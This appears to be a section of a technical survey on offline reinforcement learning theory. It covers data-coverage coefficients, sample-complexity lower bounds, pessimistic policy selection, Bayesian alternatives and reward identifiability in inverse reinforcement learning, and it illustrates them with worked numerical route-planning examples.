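*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates how requiring full coverage can make a guarantee needlessly weak. Its example has two actions, a good one that dominates the data and a bad one that is rare. With the data shares of A and B from the earlier example, always taking the good action has a coefficient of 1.001, but the theorem's bound uses the bad action's coefficient of 1,000. Pessimistic methods can avoid this problem (see "Choosing a policy the data can vouch for").

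### How quickly the guarantee weakens

For fitted Q-iteration with a complete class, Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a regret of at most ε times V_max requires about

$$n=\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{4}}$$

transitions, again up to a fixed multiplier. Their C compares the data with what any policy does at each separate step. With γ = 0.9, about 24 million candidate functions and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 20. Setting the multiplier to 1 gives these figures:

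| Worst coverage coefficient | Transitions needed for regret of 10% of V_max | Regret bound with 200 million transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 million | 10% of V_max |
| 100 | 2 billion | 32% of V_max |
| 1,000 | 20 billion | 100% of V_max |
| Infinite | No number is enough | None |

The amount of data required grows in proportion to C, and the regret bound grows with the square root of C. No policy can lose more than V_max, so the bound in the third row already guarantees nothing, even though C is still finite. Stating that "concentrability is bounded" is therefore not very informative without a value for that bound.

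The factor C comes from the problem itself, not just from the proof. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument for problems with few states. In it, the state with the largest density ratio has a reward of either +1 or −1, and every other state has a reward of 0. Only an example of that state can show which reward it has. The state's probability in the data is at most 1/C, so the expected wait for one example is at least C transitions. If C is infinite, the state never appears in the data, so Steier calls consistent improvement impossible in that case without further assumptions.

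### Environments that no dataset covers well

Sometimes no data distribution gives a small coefficient. Suppose a process has 3 actions at each of 10 steps, and no two routes lead to the same state. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, each ending in its own state-action pair. For each route, some policy reaches the final pair with probability 1. The data probabilities of these final pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one pair has a probability of 1/59,049 or less. The worst coefficient is therefore at least 59,049, even with the best possible dataset.

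Chen and Jiang demonstrate this difficulty with such a tree, in which one final pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and all the others do so with probability 1/2. Finding the better pair takes on the order of 59,049/ε² attempts, even for a learner that can explore freely and has a correct and complete set of value functions. The logarithm of the set's size is only 10 × ln 3, or about 11. The obstacle lies in the environment, so all-policy coverage is as much an assumption about it as about the data.

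Road networks are easier to cover than trees because many routes lead to the same junction. Text lacks this advantage if the state is everything written so far, because two different texts then never lead to the same state.

Large state spaces can also be easy to cover. Chen and Jiang consider environments like a grid in which the learner sees only camera images. Suppose the grid has 100 squares and 4 actions, and each image depends only on the current square. For each square, a data collector can find the policy and time step that make a visit most likely, then gather equal amounts of data from these 100 choices, picking the recorded actions at random. No policy can then visit a square at any step with a probability more than 100 times that square's probability in the data. The same limit applies to images because they depend only on the square. Picking actions at random multiplies the limit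 by 4, so the coefficient is at most 400, however many images are possible.

This is a special case of low-rank dynamics, in which the transition probabilities have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\psi_i(s').$$

After the first step, every policy's distribution over states is a combination of the same d functions ψ_i, so data from d suitably chosen policies can cover all the others. Jiang and Xie bound the coefficient by d times the number of actions. The theorem guarantees that a good data distribution exists, but the data actually collected may not follow it. If the robot in the grid never left one corner, its logs have an infinite coefficient despite the low rank.

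### Covering features instead of states

The density ratio allows for an error concentrated entirely on the worst-covered pair. If the value functions are simple, such errors may be impossible, and a smaller coefficient will do. Jiang and Xie replace C_π with the largest ratio of squared Bellman errors that the class can actually produce:

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_{\pi}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb E_{\mu}[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2]}.$$

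Suppose every value function is a weighted sum of known features φ(s, a). If the class is complete, every Bellman error is also a weighted sum u·φ(s, a), and

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi\le\max_u\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_\mu u},$$

where Σ_π and Σ_μ are the averages of φφᵀ under the policy and under the data. The data now have to cover directions in feature space, and need not contain the particular roads the policy uses.

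For example, suppose a road has two features, its length on motorway and its length on lanes, in units of 10 kilometres. Half the data come from a road that is all motorway, (1, 0), and half from one that is all lane, (0, 1). The policy always takes a new road with features (1, 1), which is not in the data, so the density ratio is infinite. Let the Bellman error be e₁ per unit of motorway and e₂ per unit of lane. The mean squared error is (e₁² + e₂²)/2 on the data and (e₁ + e₂)² on the new road. The second is at most four times the first, so the feature-based coefficient is 4.

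Evaluating a return takes even less, because the telescoping identity contains the average Bellman error and not its square. For linear functions the coefficient then falls to

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi],$$

which asks the data to cover only the policy's mean feature. Suppose the features are a constant 1 and the slope of the road, the data contain only flat roads, and the policy spends half its steps on a slope of +1 and half on −1. The data say nothing about the effect of slope, so C^sq is infinite. But the mean feature is (1, 0), the same as for a flat road, and its coefficient is 1. Errors uphill and downhill cancel. Jiang and Xie point out that this guarantees an accurate return and not an accurate value function, so it would not help anyone choose between the uphill and the downhill road.

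Both examples assume that the features describe the world correctly. If climbing adds 5 minutes and descending saves only 2, the linear form is wrong, the estimate is off by 1.5 minutes per road on average, and no amount of flat-road data would show the error. In the other example, the new road might have a queue where the motorway meets the lane, which the features would miss.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier proofs that, without completeness, feature coverage and linear realisability can leave a learner needing data exponential in the number of steps. In one construction with only two states, the learner cannot identify the best policy even with infinite data.

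### When coverage and a correct value class still fail

Bounding the density ratio for every policy (all-policy concentrability) is also not enough if the only other assumption is realisability. Chen and Jiang conjectured this, and Foster and colleagues proved it. In their example, the worst concentrability coefficient is 16, there are only two actions, and the learner knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. The number of samples it needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

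The learner has one real decision to make, at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a large group of intermediate states called "planted" states, and from there to X, which pays 1 at every step, or to Y, which pays 0. The environment also contains "unplanted" intermediate states, which no policy can reach from the start. They lead to Y or to a further state, Z. The learner does not know which intermediate states are planted, or which of these two worlds it is in:

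| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X (otherwise Y) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z (otherwise Y) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of data from intermediate states leading to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 2, where action 1 is worth 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

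(The values omit a common factor of γ²/(1 − γ).) Action 1 is best in World 1 and action 2 is best in World 2. But the data contain planted and unplanted states in their natural proportions, so the next states have the same frequencies in both worlds.

The value functions do not solve this problem. Within each world, planted and unplanted states have equal values, because the reward in Z exactly offsets their different chances of reaching Z. Observing that reward would immediately identify the world, but the data contain no transitions that start in Z. Omitting these transitions does not raise the coefficient, because no policy reaches Z from the start.

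The only remaining way to tell the worlds apart is to see the same intermediate state more than once, because a state that has led to X cannot later lead to Z. With enough states, repeats almost never happen. A 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible images. If each were a state, the proof shows that even 500 million transitions would not reliably distinguish the worlds, and any algorithm would have substantial regret in at least one version of the problem.

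The data would be more useful if they covered fewer states, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data left out the unplanted states, a learner could count how often intermediate states lead to X, and a few dozen transitions would usually be enough to tell 1/4 from 1/2. Trying action 2 a few dozen times would work equally well.

The previous result relies on unreachable states, which real logs do not contain. A second theorem avoids them by using data from a mixture of policies. Its construction stacks several layers of planted and unplanted states, so that policies can reach Z but almost never do. The number of samples must then grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coefficient or in 1/(1 − γ).

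### Assumptions that restore learning

Each of the following conditions makes learning possible when added to coverage and realisability. The example violates all of them.

| Extra assumption | Why the example violates it |
|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | The class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states |
| A small class of environment models that contains the true one | Each possible planted set is a different model, so the logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to the number of states |
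| Deterministic transitions, which remove the noise in the Bellman error | Intermediate states lead to X, Y or Z by chance |
| Coverage of every possible next state, from any state | Unplanted states lead to Z, which has no data |
| Whole trajectories and values linear in known features for every policy | The data are isolated transitions, some from states that no trajectory visits |

In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2020) prove the guarantee for coverage of every next state. They require P(s′|s, a)/μ(s′) to stay below a constant for all s, a and s′, and the data to include every action in every state. Their method compares candidate functions in pairs, merging state-action pairs when each candidate gives them similar values. The required sample size is proportional to C²/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the factor multiplying C² is 10¹²,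 compared with 10⁶ under completeness.

Whole trajectories help for a different reason. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) shows that the problem becomes well-behaved if the learner skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. Skipping a state requires knowing what happened afterwards, which a trajectory records and a single transition does not. The bound on the number of trajectories is about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², with H steps and d features. For C = 16, H = 10, d = 2 and a regret of 1 out of a possible 10, that is about ten trillion. The polynomial dependence settles the theoretical question, but the bound is too large for anyone to use it to certify a system. The paper also leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

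Trajectories do not help if the learner has a correct value function only for the policy it wants to evaluate. Jia and colleagues construct problems where C grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps, yet evaluation takes exponentially many trajectories. They trace the difficulty to coverage in a simplified process, which merges all states that have the same values under every function in the value class. In the planted example, after the intermediate states are merged, the process reaches Z with probability 3/8. Since the data do not include Z, the merged coefficient is infinite, while the ordinary one is 16. A small coverage coefficient computed from states and actions alone therefore does not rule out this difficulty.

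Most guarantees instead assume completeness, which, as Steier notes, people can rarely check. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that when the data cover only some policies, a complete class that contains the optimal value function may still not be enough for learning, although linear classes with the same properties are learnable.

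## Choosing a policy the data can vouch for

The regret bounds for fitted Q-iteration require data on every candidate policy, because the learner may pick a policy whose return it has overestimated. Pessimism removes that requirement. It ranks policies by a lower confidence bound, which the true return very probably exceeds, instead of by the estimated return. A policy that the data cover poorly has a wide margin of error and therefore a low bound.

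### Two routes with different amounts of data

Suppose passengers rate routes from 0 to 1. Ten thousand ratings of the ring road average 0.70, and four ratings of the canal road average 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, the bound behind the basic guarantee of supervised learning, gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n ratings. With 95% confidence for each route, the lower bounds are:

| Route | Ratings | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
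|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| Canal road | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

An app that ranks routes by their average picks the canal road, and a pessimistic app picks the ring road.

Jiang and Xie give a two-line proof that this rule limits regret. Write r(a) for an option's true mean, L(a) for its lower bound, â for the option with the highest lower bound, and c for any option used as a comparison. Then

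$$r(c)-r(\hat a)=[r(c)-L(c)]+[L(c)-L(\hat a)]+[L(\hat a)-r(\hat a)]$$

$$\le\; r(c)-L(c).$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest lower bound. The last bracket, which is the overestimate that caused the regret in the example with actions A and B, is not positive either, as long as L(â) really is a lower bound. That leaves the first bracket, which is at most twice the margin for c. Uncertainty about the other options doesn't affect this limit, except through a small correction needed because all the bounds have to hold at once. For two routes, the correction barely changes the ring road's bound and lowers the canal road's to 0.16.

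The proof does not show that the ring road is better. If the canal road's true mean is 0.90, the pessimistic app loses 0.20 per trip. The regret bound relative to the canal road is 2 × 0.68 = 1.36, which exceeds the whole rating scale.

Ranking by averages can do much worse. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a problem where the best option makes up most of the data and always gives a reward of 0.5, while each rare option gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If ten rare options appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1 and so has a higher average than the best option. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem where the best option makes up over 90% of the data and ranking by averages still has an expected regret of almost 0.3. In such problems,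 the regret of the pessimistic rule shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Coverage of a single policy

For problems with states, Rashidinejad and colleagues also use the largest density ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data, but they require it to be finite for only one policy. They write C\* for this largest ratio when the policy is optimal. If an optimal policy collected the data, C\* is 1. If there is only one decision, C\* is one divided by the best option's share of the data.

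Their regret bounds for N examples, S states and rewards between 0 and 1 are as follows, leaving out logarithms and fixed multipliers:

| Problem | Regret of the pessimistic method | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, C\* at least 2 | √(C\*/N) | √(C\*/N) |
| One decision in each of several states | √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Many steps | √(SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C\* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

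With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and C\* = 10, the many-step method needs about 100 million examples to reduce the regret to 1 out of a possible 10. The lower bound is about 900,000. Rashidinejad and colleagues think a sharper penalty would close most of this gap.

The S/N term comes from states where the data never show the best action. Suppose an optimal policy collected the data. A state with probability p is missing from N examples with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected share of decisions made in states with no data. Each state adds at most about 0.37/N, which happens when p is about 1/N, so S states add at most about 0.37S/N. With 1,000 states and 10,000 examples, that is 3.7% of decisions. Rashidinejad and colleagues write that a pessimistic learner has "absolutely no basis" for finding the right action in a state where it has never seen that action.

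When the data is good, a learner can sometimes do well without pessimism. If there is one decision and more than half of the data shows the best option, copying the most common choice has a regret that shrinks exponentially with N. With several states, however, copying can keep picking wrong actions no matter how much data there is. At C\* = 1.1, the demonstrators can be wrong slightly more often than right in states that make up 10% of decisions, and copying the majority then picks the wrong action in all of those states. A pessimistic learner avoids this because it also uses the recorded rewards.

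A very large penalty makes the pessimistic rule copy the most common choice in the data, and a very small one makes it rank by averages again. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, no fixed setting of the penalty is optimal for both nearly expert data and more mixed data.

### The worst value function that fits the data

Over many steps, a policy's margin of error depends on its coverage coefficient. That coefficient depends on where the policy goes, which the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a method that gets around this:

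1. For each policy π, keep every candidate value function whose estimated Bellman error on the data is below a threshold. The threshold is loose enough that the true function Q^π very probably stays in. The remaining functions form the version space.
2. Score π by the lowest return that any function in its version space predicts.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the Q-learning example, nobody had driven the lane from junction Y, and the app's initial guess of 0 made the road to Y look far too good. No recorded trip contradicts any value for the lane, so the version space contains every value that the class of functions allows. If the lowest is −200, going through Y and down the lane scores −10 + 0.9 × (−200) = −190. Taking the motorway from Y scores −28 and the direct route scores −15, so the app now takes the direct route.

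The regret bound is

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where π_c is any comparison policy. By the two-line argument, regret is at most the true return of π_c minus its score. The function that produced this score has a small Bellman error on the data. The density-ratio inequality converts this into a small error under the occupancy of π_c, and Bellman-error telescoping converts that into a small error in the return. No other policy's coefficient appears. In the earlier example where the good action dominated the data, the relevant coefficient falls from 1,000 to 1.001, so the theorem needs about a thousandth of the data.

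The assumptions about the value functions also become weaker. Bellman completeness has to hold only for π_c, where the lower bound must be close to the true value. For every other policy, the lower bound only has to be valid. It is valid if the class contains Q^π, because Q^π has no Bellman error and so the threshold doesn't remove it.

### A penalty at every step

Searching a version space is expensive. Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang introduced, uses ordinary regression as fitted Q-iteration does, but subtracts a penalty from each state-action pair's value in every round. The regret is then at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path. In a table, the penalty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits. With linear features φ, it is

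$$b(s,a)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data, with a small addition that keeps it invertible, and β sets the confidence level.

The calculation that takes less compute requires stronger assumptions. Subtracting a penalty can produce a function outside the class, so theorems usually assume that one Bellman update maps any function into the class. Jiang and Xie show that, for linear features, this assumption implies that the environment has low-rank dynamics with those features.

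Pessimistic value iteration also requires the data to cover more than the version-space bound does. In the earlier example with flat roads, errors on the uphill and downhill roads cancelled, so the coefficient for estimating the return was 1. The version-space bound can use this coefficient, but pessimistic value iteration can't because it penalises the uphill and downhill roads separately, and the penalties add up instead of cancelling.

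### The worst model that fits the data

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply pessimism to models of the environment, meaning estimates of its transition probabilities. Their method finds the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely and keeps every candidate that is close to it on average over the data. It then chooses the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these models. If the true model is one of |M| candidates, the regret against π_c is at most of order

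$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\dagger}=\max_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_c}}[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2]}{\mathbb E_{\mu}[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2]}.$$

Here P is the true model, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event.

C† is never larger than the largest density ratio and can be much smaller. Suppose the data and the comparison policy both stay on motorways, but the policy uses a junction that is missing from the data. The density ratio is then infinite. But if every candidate model gives all motorway junctions the same chance of a jam, the error at the missing junction equals the error at the recorded ones, and C† is 1. This requires the junctions to actually be alike, which the data cannot confirm for the missing one.

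This version doesn't need Bellman completeness. Its bound also has no term for the number of policies, so the comparison can include policies whose choices depend on the whole history. Uehara and Sun point out that this matters when the data do not cover an optimal policy, because the data may still cover a good history-dependent policy. They acknowledge that researchers usually consider a correct class of models a stronger assumption than a correct class of value functions.

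### As good as the best covered policy

Uehara and Sun's bound holds for all comparison policies at once. With high probability, therefore,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi_c}\bigl[J(\pi_c)-\mathrm{error}(C_{\pi_c})\bigr],$$

where the error grows with the square root of the coefficient. For example, the error might be 0.1 × √C, and there might be four comparison policies:

| Comparison policy | True return | Coefficient | Return guaranteed by this comparison |
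|---|---|---|---|
| The policy that collected the data | 6 | 1 | 5.90 |
| A moderate improvement | 8 | 10 | 7.68 |
| A large improvement | 9 | 1,000 | 5.84 |
| The optimal policy | 10 | Infinite | None |

The theorem guarantees that the learned policy has a return of at least 7.68, though it may do better. The learner does not need to know any of these coefficients, but anyone judging the result does, because without a covered policy of known quality the bound gives no number for the return.

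The guarantee gives no assurance of safety in situations where the data contain no safe behaviour. Suppose that in every recorded flood, drivers took the underpass and got stuck. The hill road would have been safe, but nobody tried it. Any policy that uses the hill road in a flood has an infinite coefficient, so the theorem only compares the learned policy with policies that get stuck. Pessimism can even rule out the safe choice. If the lowest value for the hill road that fits the data is below the known value of getting stuck, the app will choose the underpass.

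Rashidinejad and colleagues mention a relaxed condition under which the coefficient can exclude a small part of the comparison policy's occupancy. Excluding it adds a term to the regret. If floods make up 0.01% of the occupancy, the extra term may be tiny. But regret is an average, so it can be small even if every flood ends in disaster.

A variant that Jiang and Xie attribute to Bhardwaj and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee. It maximises the worst-case difference between a policy's return and that of a fixed reference policy. The reference policy scores 0 under every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least 0. As long as the true model is among the candidates kept, the chosen policy cannot be worse than the reference. This is reassuring only if the reference policy is acceptable.

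### Low regret and high return

Normally, minimising regret is the same as maximising return, because the best possible return is a fixed number. Under pessimism they differ, because the best possible return varies between candidate models. For example, if a familiar road is known to be worth 0.5 and the data are consistent with a new road being worth either 0.2 or 0.8, the best possible return is 0.5 in one model and 0.8 in the other.

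| Policy | Return if the new road is worth 0.2 | Return if it is worth 0.8 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the familiar road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Always the new road | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A fair coin decides | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A learner that maximises its worst-case return always takes the familiar road, while one that minimises its worst-case regret chooses at random and takes the unknown road half the time. Jiang and Xie use a similar example and treat the choice between the two objectives as a matter of preference. The choice matters a great deal for safety, because a method with an excellent regret guarantee may, by design, risk an option that the data barely cover. Conversely, the app that drives into the flooded underpass has no regret compared with the covered policies, but its return is terrible.

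### Pessimism with neural networks

Some form of caution is clearly useful in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes 2019 experiments in which standard deep learning methods, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had collected the data. The gap grew with the size of the dataset.

The theorems are harder to carry over to neural networks. When value functions are linear, finding the worst one is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. Che likewise reports a polynomial-time algorithm for linear features under Bellman completeness and single-policy coverage. With neural networks, the search becomes a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, because estimating the Bellman error requires fitting a second function. Jiang and Xie (2025) report some successes with such problems but say these are difficult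 to tune.

An existing neural version of the worst-case search therefore uses ordinary step-by-step value updates instead. Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee. In a task with a fixed number of steps, these updates fit the values for the last step first, freeze them, and work backwards. But the worst case is defined by the lowest return from the start of the task, and by the time the algorithm reaches the start, it can no longer adjust the later values.

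Pessimistic value iteration is easier to combine with a neural network, but it needs a reliable margin of error for every state-action pair. A common shortcut is to treat the network's last layer as fixed linear features and apply the formula for b(s, a). This also breaks the guarantee, because the network learned those features from the same data and may give an unfamiliar state-action pair nearly the same features as a familiar one. The penalty for the unfamiliar pair would then be too small.

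Conservative Q-learning, a popular alternative, lowers its value estimates for all actions during training and raises them for actions in the data, without using an explicit margin of error. Rawat notes that the theorem behind it gives a lower bound on the policy's average value, not on the value of each action. Suppose a policy takes two actions equally often, with true values of 0.6 and 0.2. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.5 satisfy such a bound because they average 0.3, below the true average of 0.4. But they overestimate the worse action by 0.3 and make it look like the better one.

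Another problem arises when a single network represents the whole policy. The proofs for the efficient algorithms assume that the learner can improve its action in each state separately, but a change to a shared network that helps in one state can do harm in another. The learner can balance these effects over the data, but the guarantee concerns the states that the comparison policy visits. Even with good coverage, gains and losses in different states can cancel under one distribution and not under the other. Jiang and Xie list an efficient method for policies of this kind as an open problem, so a general proof about pessimism does not yet cover a deep learning system described as pessimistic.

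### When caution costs too much

A pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered actions even though, as Steier notes, their true value might be high. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward this can lose. Their simplest experiment has two options, but the dataset contains only one of them, which gives a reward of 1 with 50% probability. They trained several models on the data and measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed. Uncertainty was about ten times as high for the unseen option as for the familiar one. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always chose the familiar option, however good the unseen one was. If the unseen option gave a reward of 1 with 90% probability, this agent would collect about 50 over 100 rounds instead of about 90.

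Their alternative is a Bayesian agent that maximises its average return over the models that fit the data, instead of its return under the worst one, and can change its behaviour as it gains experience after training. In the experiment, it briefly tried the unseen option and then settled on whichever option was better. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unseen option was bad and much better when it was good.

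They then built a full algorithm on this principle and ran it on 33 benchmark datasets. Overall it matched the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven of the datasets. On realistic tasks it did best where the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. Removing the penalty brought back the overestimation that pessimism is meant to prevent, and the algorithm controlled it by simulating much longer sequences, often of 64 to 512 steps. The algorithm multiplies the estimated value at the end of an H-step simulation by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.006 after 512, so an overestimate at the end of a long simulation has little effect. Versions with short simulations failed. The algorithm also stops a simulation when its models disagree too much, so it still depends on neural uncertainty estimates.

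These results are good evidence that a high average return on benchmarks does not require explicit pessimism, but they do not replace the worst-case guarantee. Uehara and Sun also analyse a Bayesian method without explicit penalties, whose guarantee holds on average over the prior, the probabilities that the learner gave to the models before seeing data. If the prior gives too little weight to the dangerous possibilities, the average will look better than it should. An agent that learns by trying unseen options also has to survive trying them. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, a bad choice lost at most one round's reward, whereas in the "Heaven or Hell" problem a single bad choice is permanent.

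## When behaviour or preferences determine a reward

The methods described so far learn from data that record a reward for every transition. For many tasks nobody can record one, so developers infer the reward from how people behave or which outcomes they prefer. Theorists first ask how precisely unlimited data would determine the reward, and then how much data is needed. The rewards that fit the data make up the feasible set. The data identify the reward exactly if this set contains only one, and partially if it contains several. A finite dataset can't narrow the set further than unlimited data of the same kind, and usually narrows it much less.

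### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe its key difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere is always in this set, since it makes every policy optimal. Another reward in the set assigns 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to any other action, which only restates what the expert did. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This heuristic gives a single answer, but the expert's behaviour doesn't imply that choice.

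Less trivial rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the navigation app, the road to junction Y has a reward of −10 and the motorway from Y has −20. Let Φ be 10 at Y and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the road's reward becomes −10 + 9 = −1 and the motorway's becomes −20 − 10 = −30. The return is −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28, the same as before, because the amount shaping adds on entering a junction is cancelled, after discounting, by the amount it subtracts on leaving.

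*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

### Reading a reward from action probabilities

An expert who always takes the best action shows only which action is best. An expert who sometimes takes worse ones can show how much worse they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the discounted sum of R(s, a) − λ log π(a|s). The second term rewards randomness, and the temperature λ > 0 sets how much. Let V(s) be the expert's best achievable value from state s, including this bonus, and let P(s′|s,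 a) be the transition probabilities. The expert's policy is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ still doesn't know V. Nor does consistency settle it. Put any function v in place of V and compute the reward from the formula. The expert's value function must satisfy

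$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\lambda}\right).$$

The computed reward makes v a solution, because the right-hand side becomes λ log Σ π(a|s)exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s). Discounting makes the solution unique. Every choice of v therefore gives a reward under which the expert would behave exactly as observed.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 junctions and three roads at each, there are 300 rewards to find. The three probabilities at a junction sum to one, so the policy gives only 200 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per junction. A driver who favours the road to Y may like the road itself or being at Y, and we cannot tell which from the driver's choices in this one environment.

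The result depends on the kind of randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to other smooth bonuses for randomness, but not to an epsilon-greedy expert, who chooses uniformly at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the best action. This expert tries every action, so the data have full coverage. But the expert takes a slightly worse action as often as a disastrous one, so an observer can't infer the difference between them from their frequencies.

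### A second environment or discount rate

Cao and colleagues remove the freedom by observing two experts who have the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities. Write γ̃ and P̃ for the second expert's. If the observer changes the first expert's assumed value function by w, the inferred reward changes by w(s) − γΣP(s′|s, a)w(s′). The second expert's behaviour allows similar changes. The two experts pin the reward down, up to one constant added everywhere, if the equation

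$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems value-distinguishing.

Suppose two drivers have the same rewards but different discount rates, γ and γ̃, and each day a driver in either of two towns can stay or go to the other. Subtracting one driver's log-probabilities from the other's cancels the shared rewards. The difference in value between the towns is then a known combination of log-probabilities divided by γ − γ̃. In theory, any two different discount rates will do. But with rates of 0.91 and 0.90, the division multiplies errors in the estimated log-probabilities by about 100, compared with 2.5 for rates of 0.9 and 0.5. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that the linear equations must be well conditioned, meaning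 that small errors in the inputs do not produce large errors in the solution.

A second discount rate doesn't help if the driver's choices never affect where the driver ends up, because patience then has no influence on those choices. The driver behaves the same way at both rates.

### Actions too rare to see

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state and that π(a|s) > 0 for every action. An entropy-regularised expert meets the second condition. For the observer to learn the action probabilities, Cao and colleagues assume that every state appears infinitely often in the record, as the Q-learning theorem also requires. A footnote gives the condition that makes this possible, which is that every state can be reached from every other state.

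The requirement is hard to meet because the reward depends on the logarithm of an action's probability, so tiny differences in probability can imply large differences in reward. If two actions lead to the same next state and have probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, their rewards differ by ln(1,000), or 6.9, at temperature 1. Yet there is a 99% chance that a record of 10,000 visits to the state contains neither action.

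| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| True log-probability | −13.8 | −20.7 |
| Expected count in 10,000 visits | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Log-probability after adding one imaginary observation | −9.2 | −9.2 |

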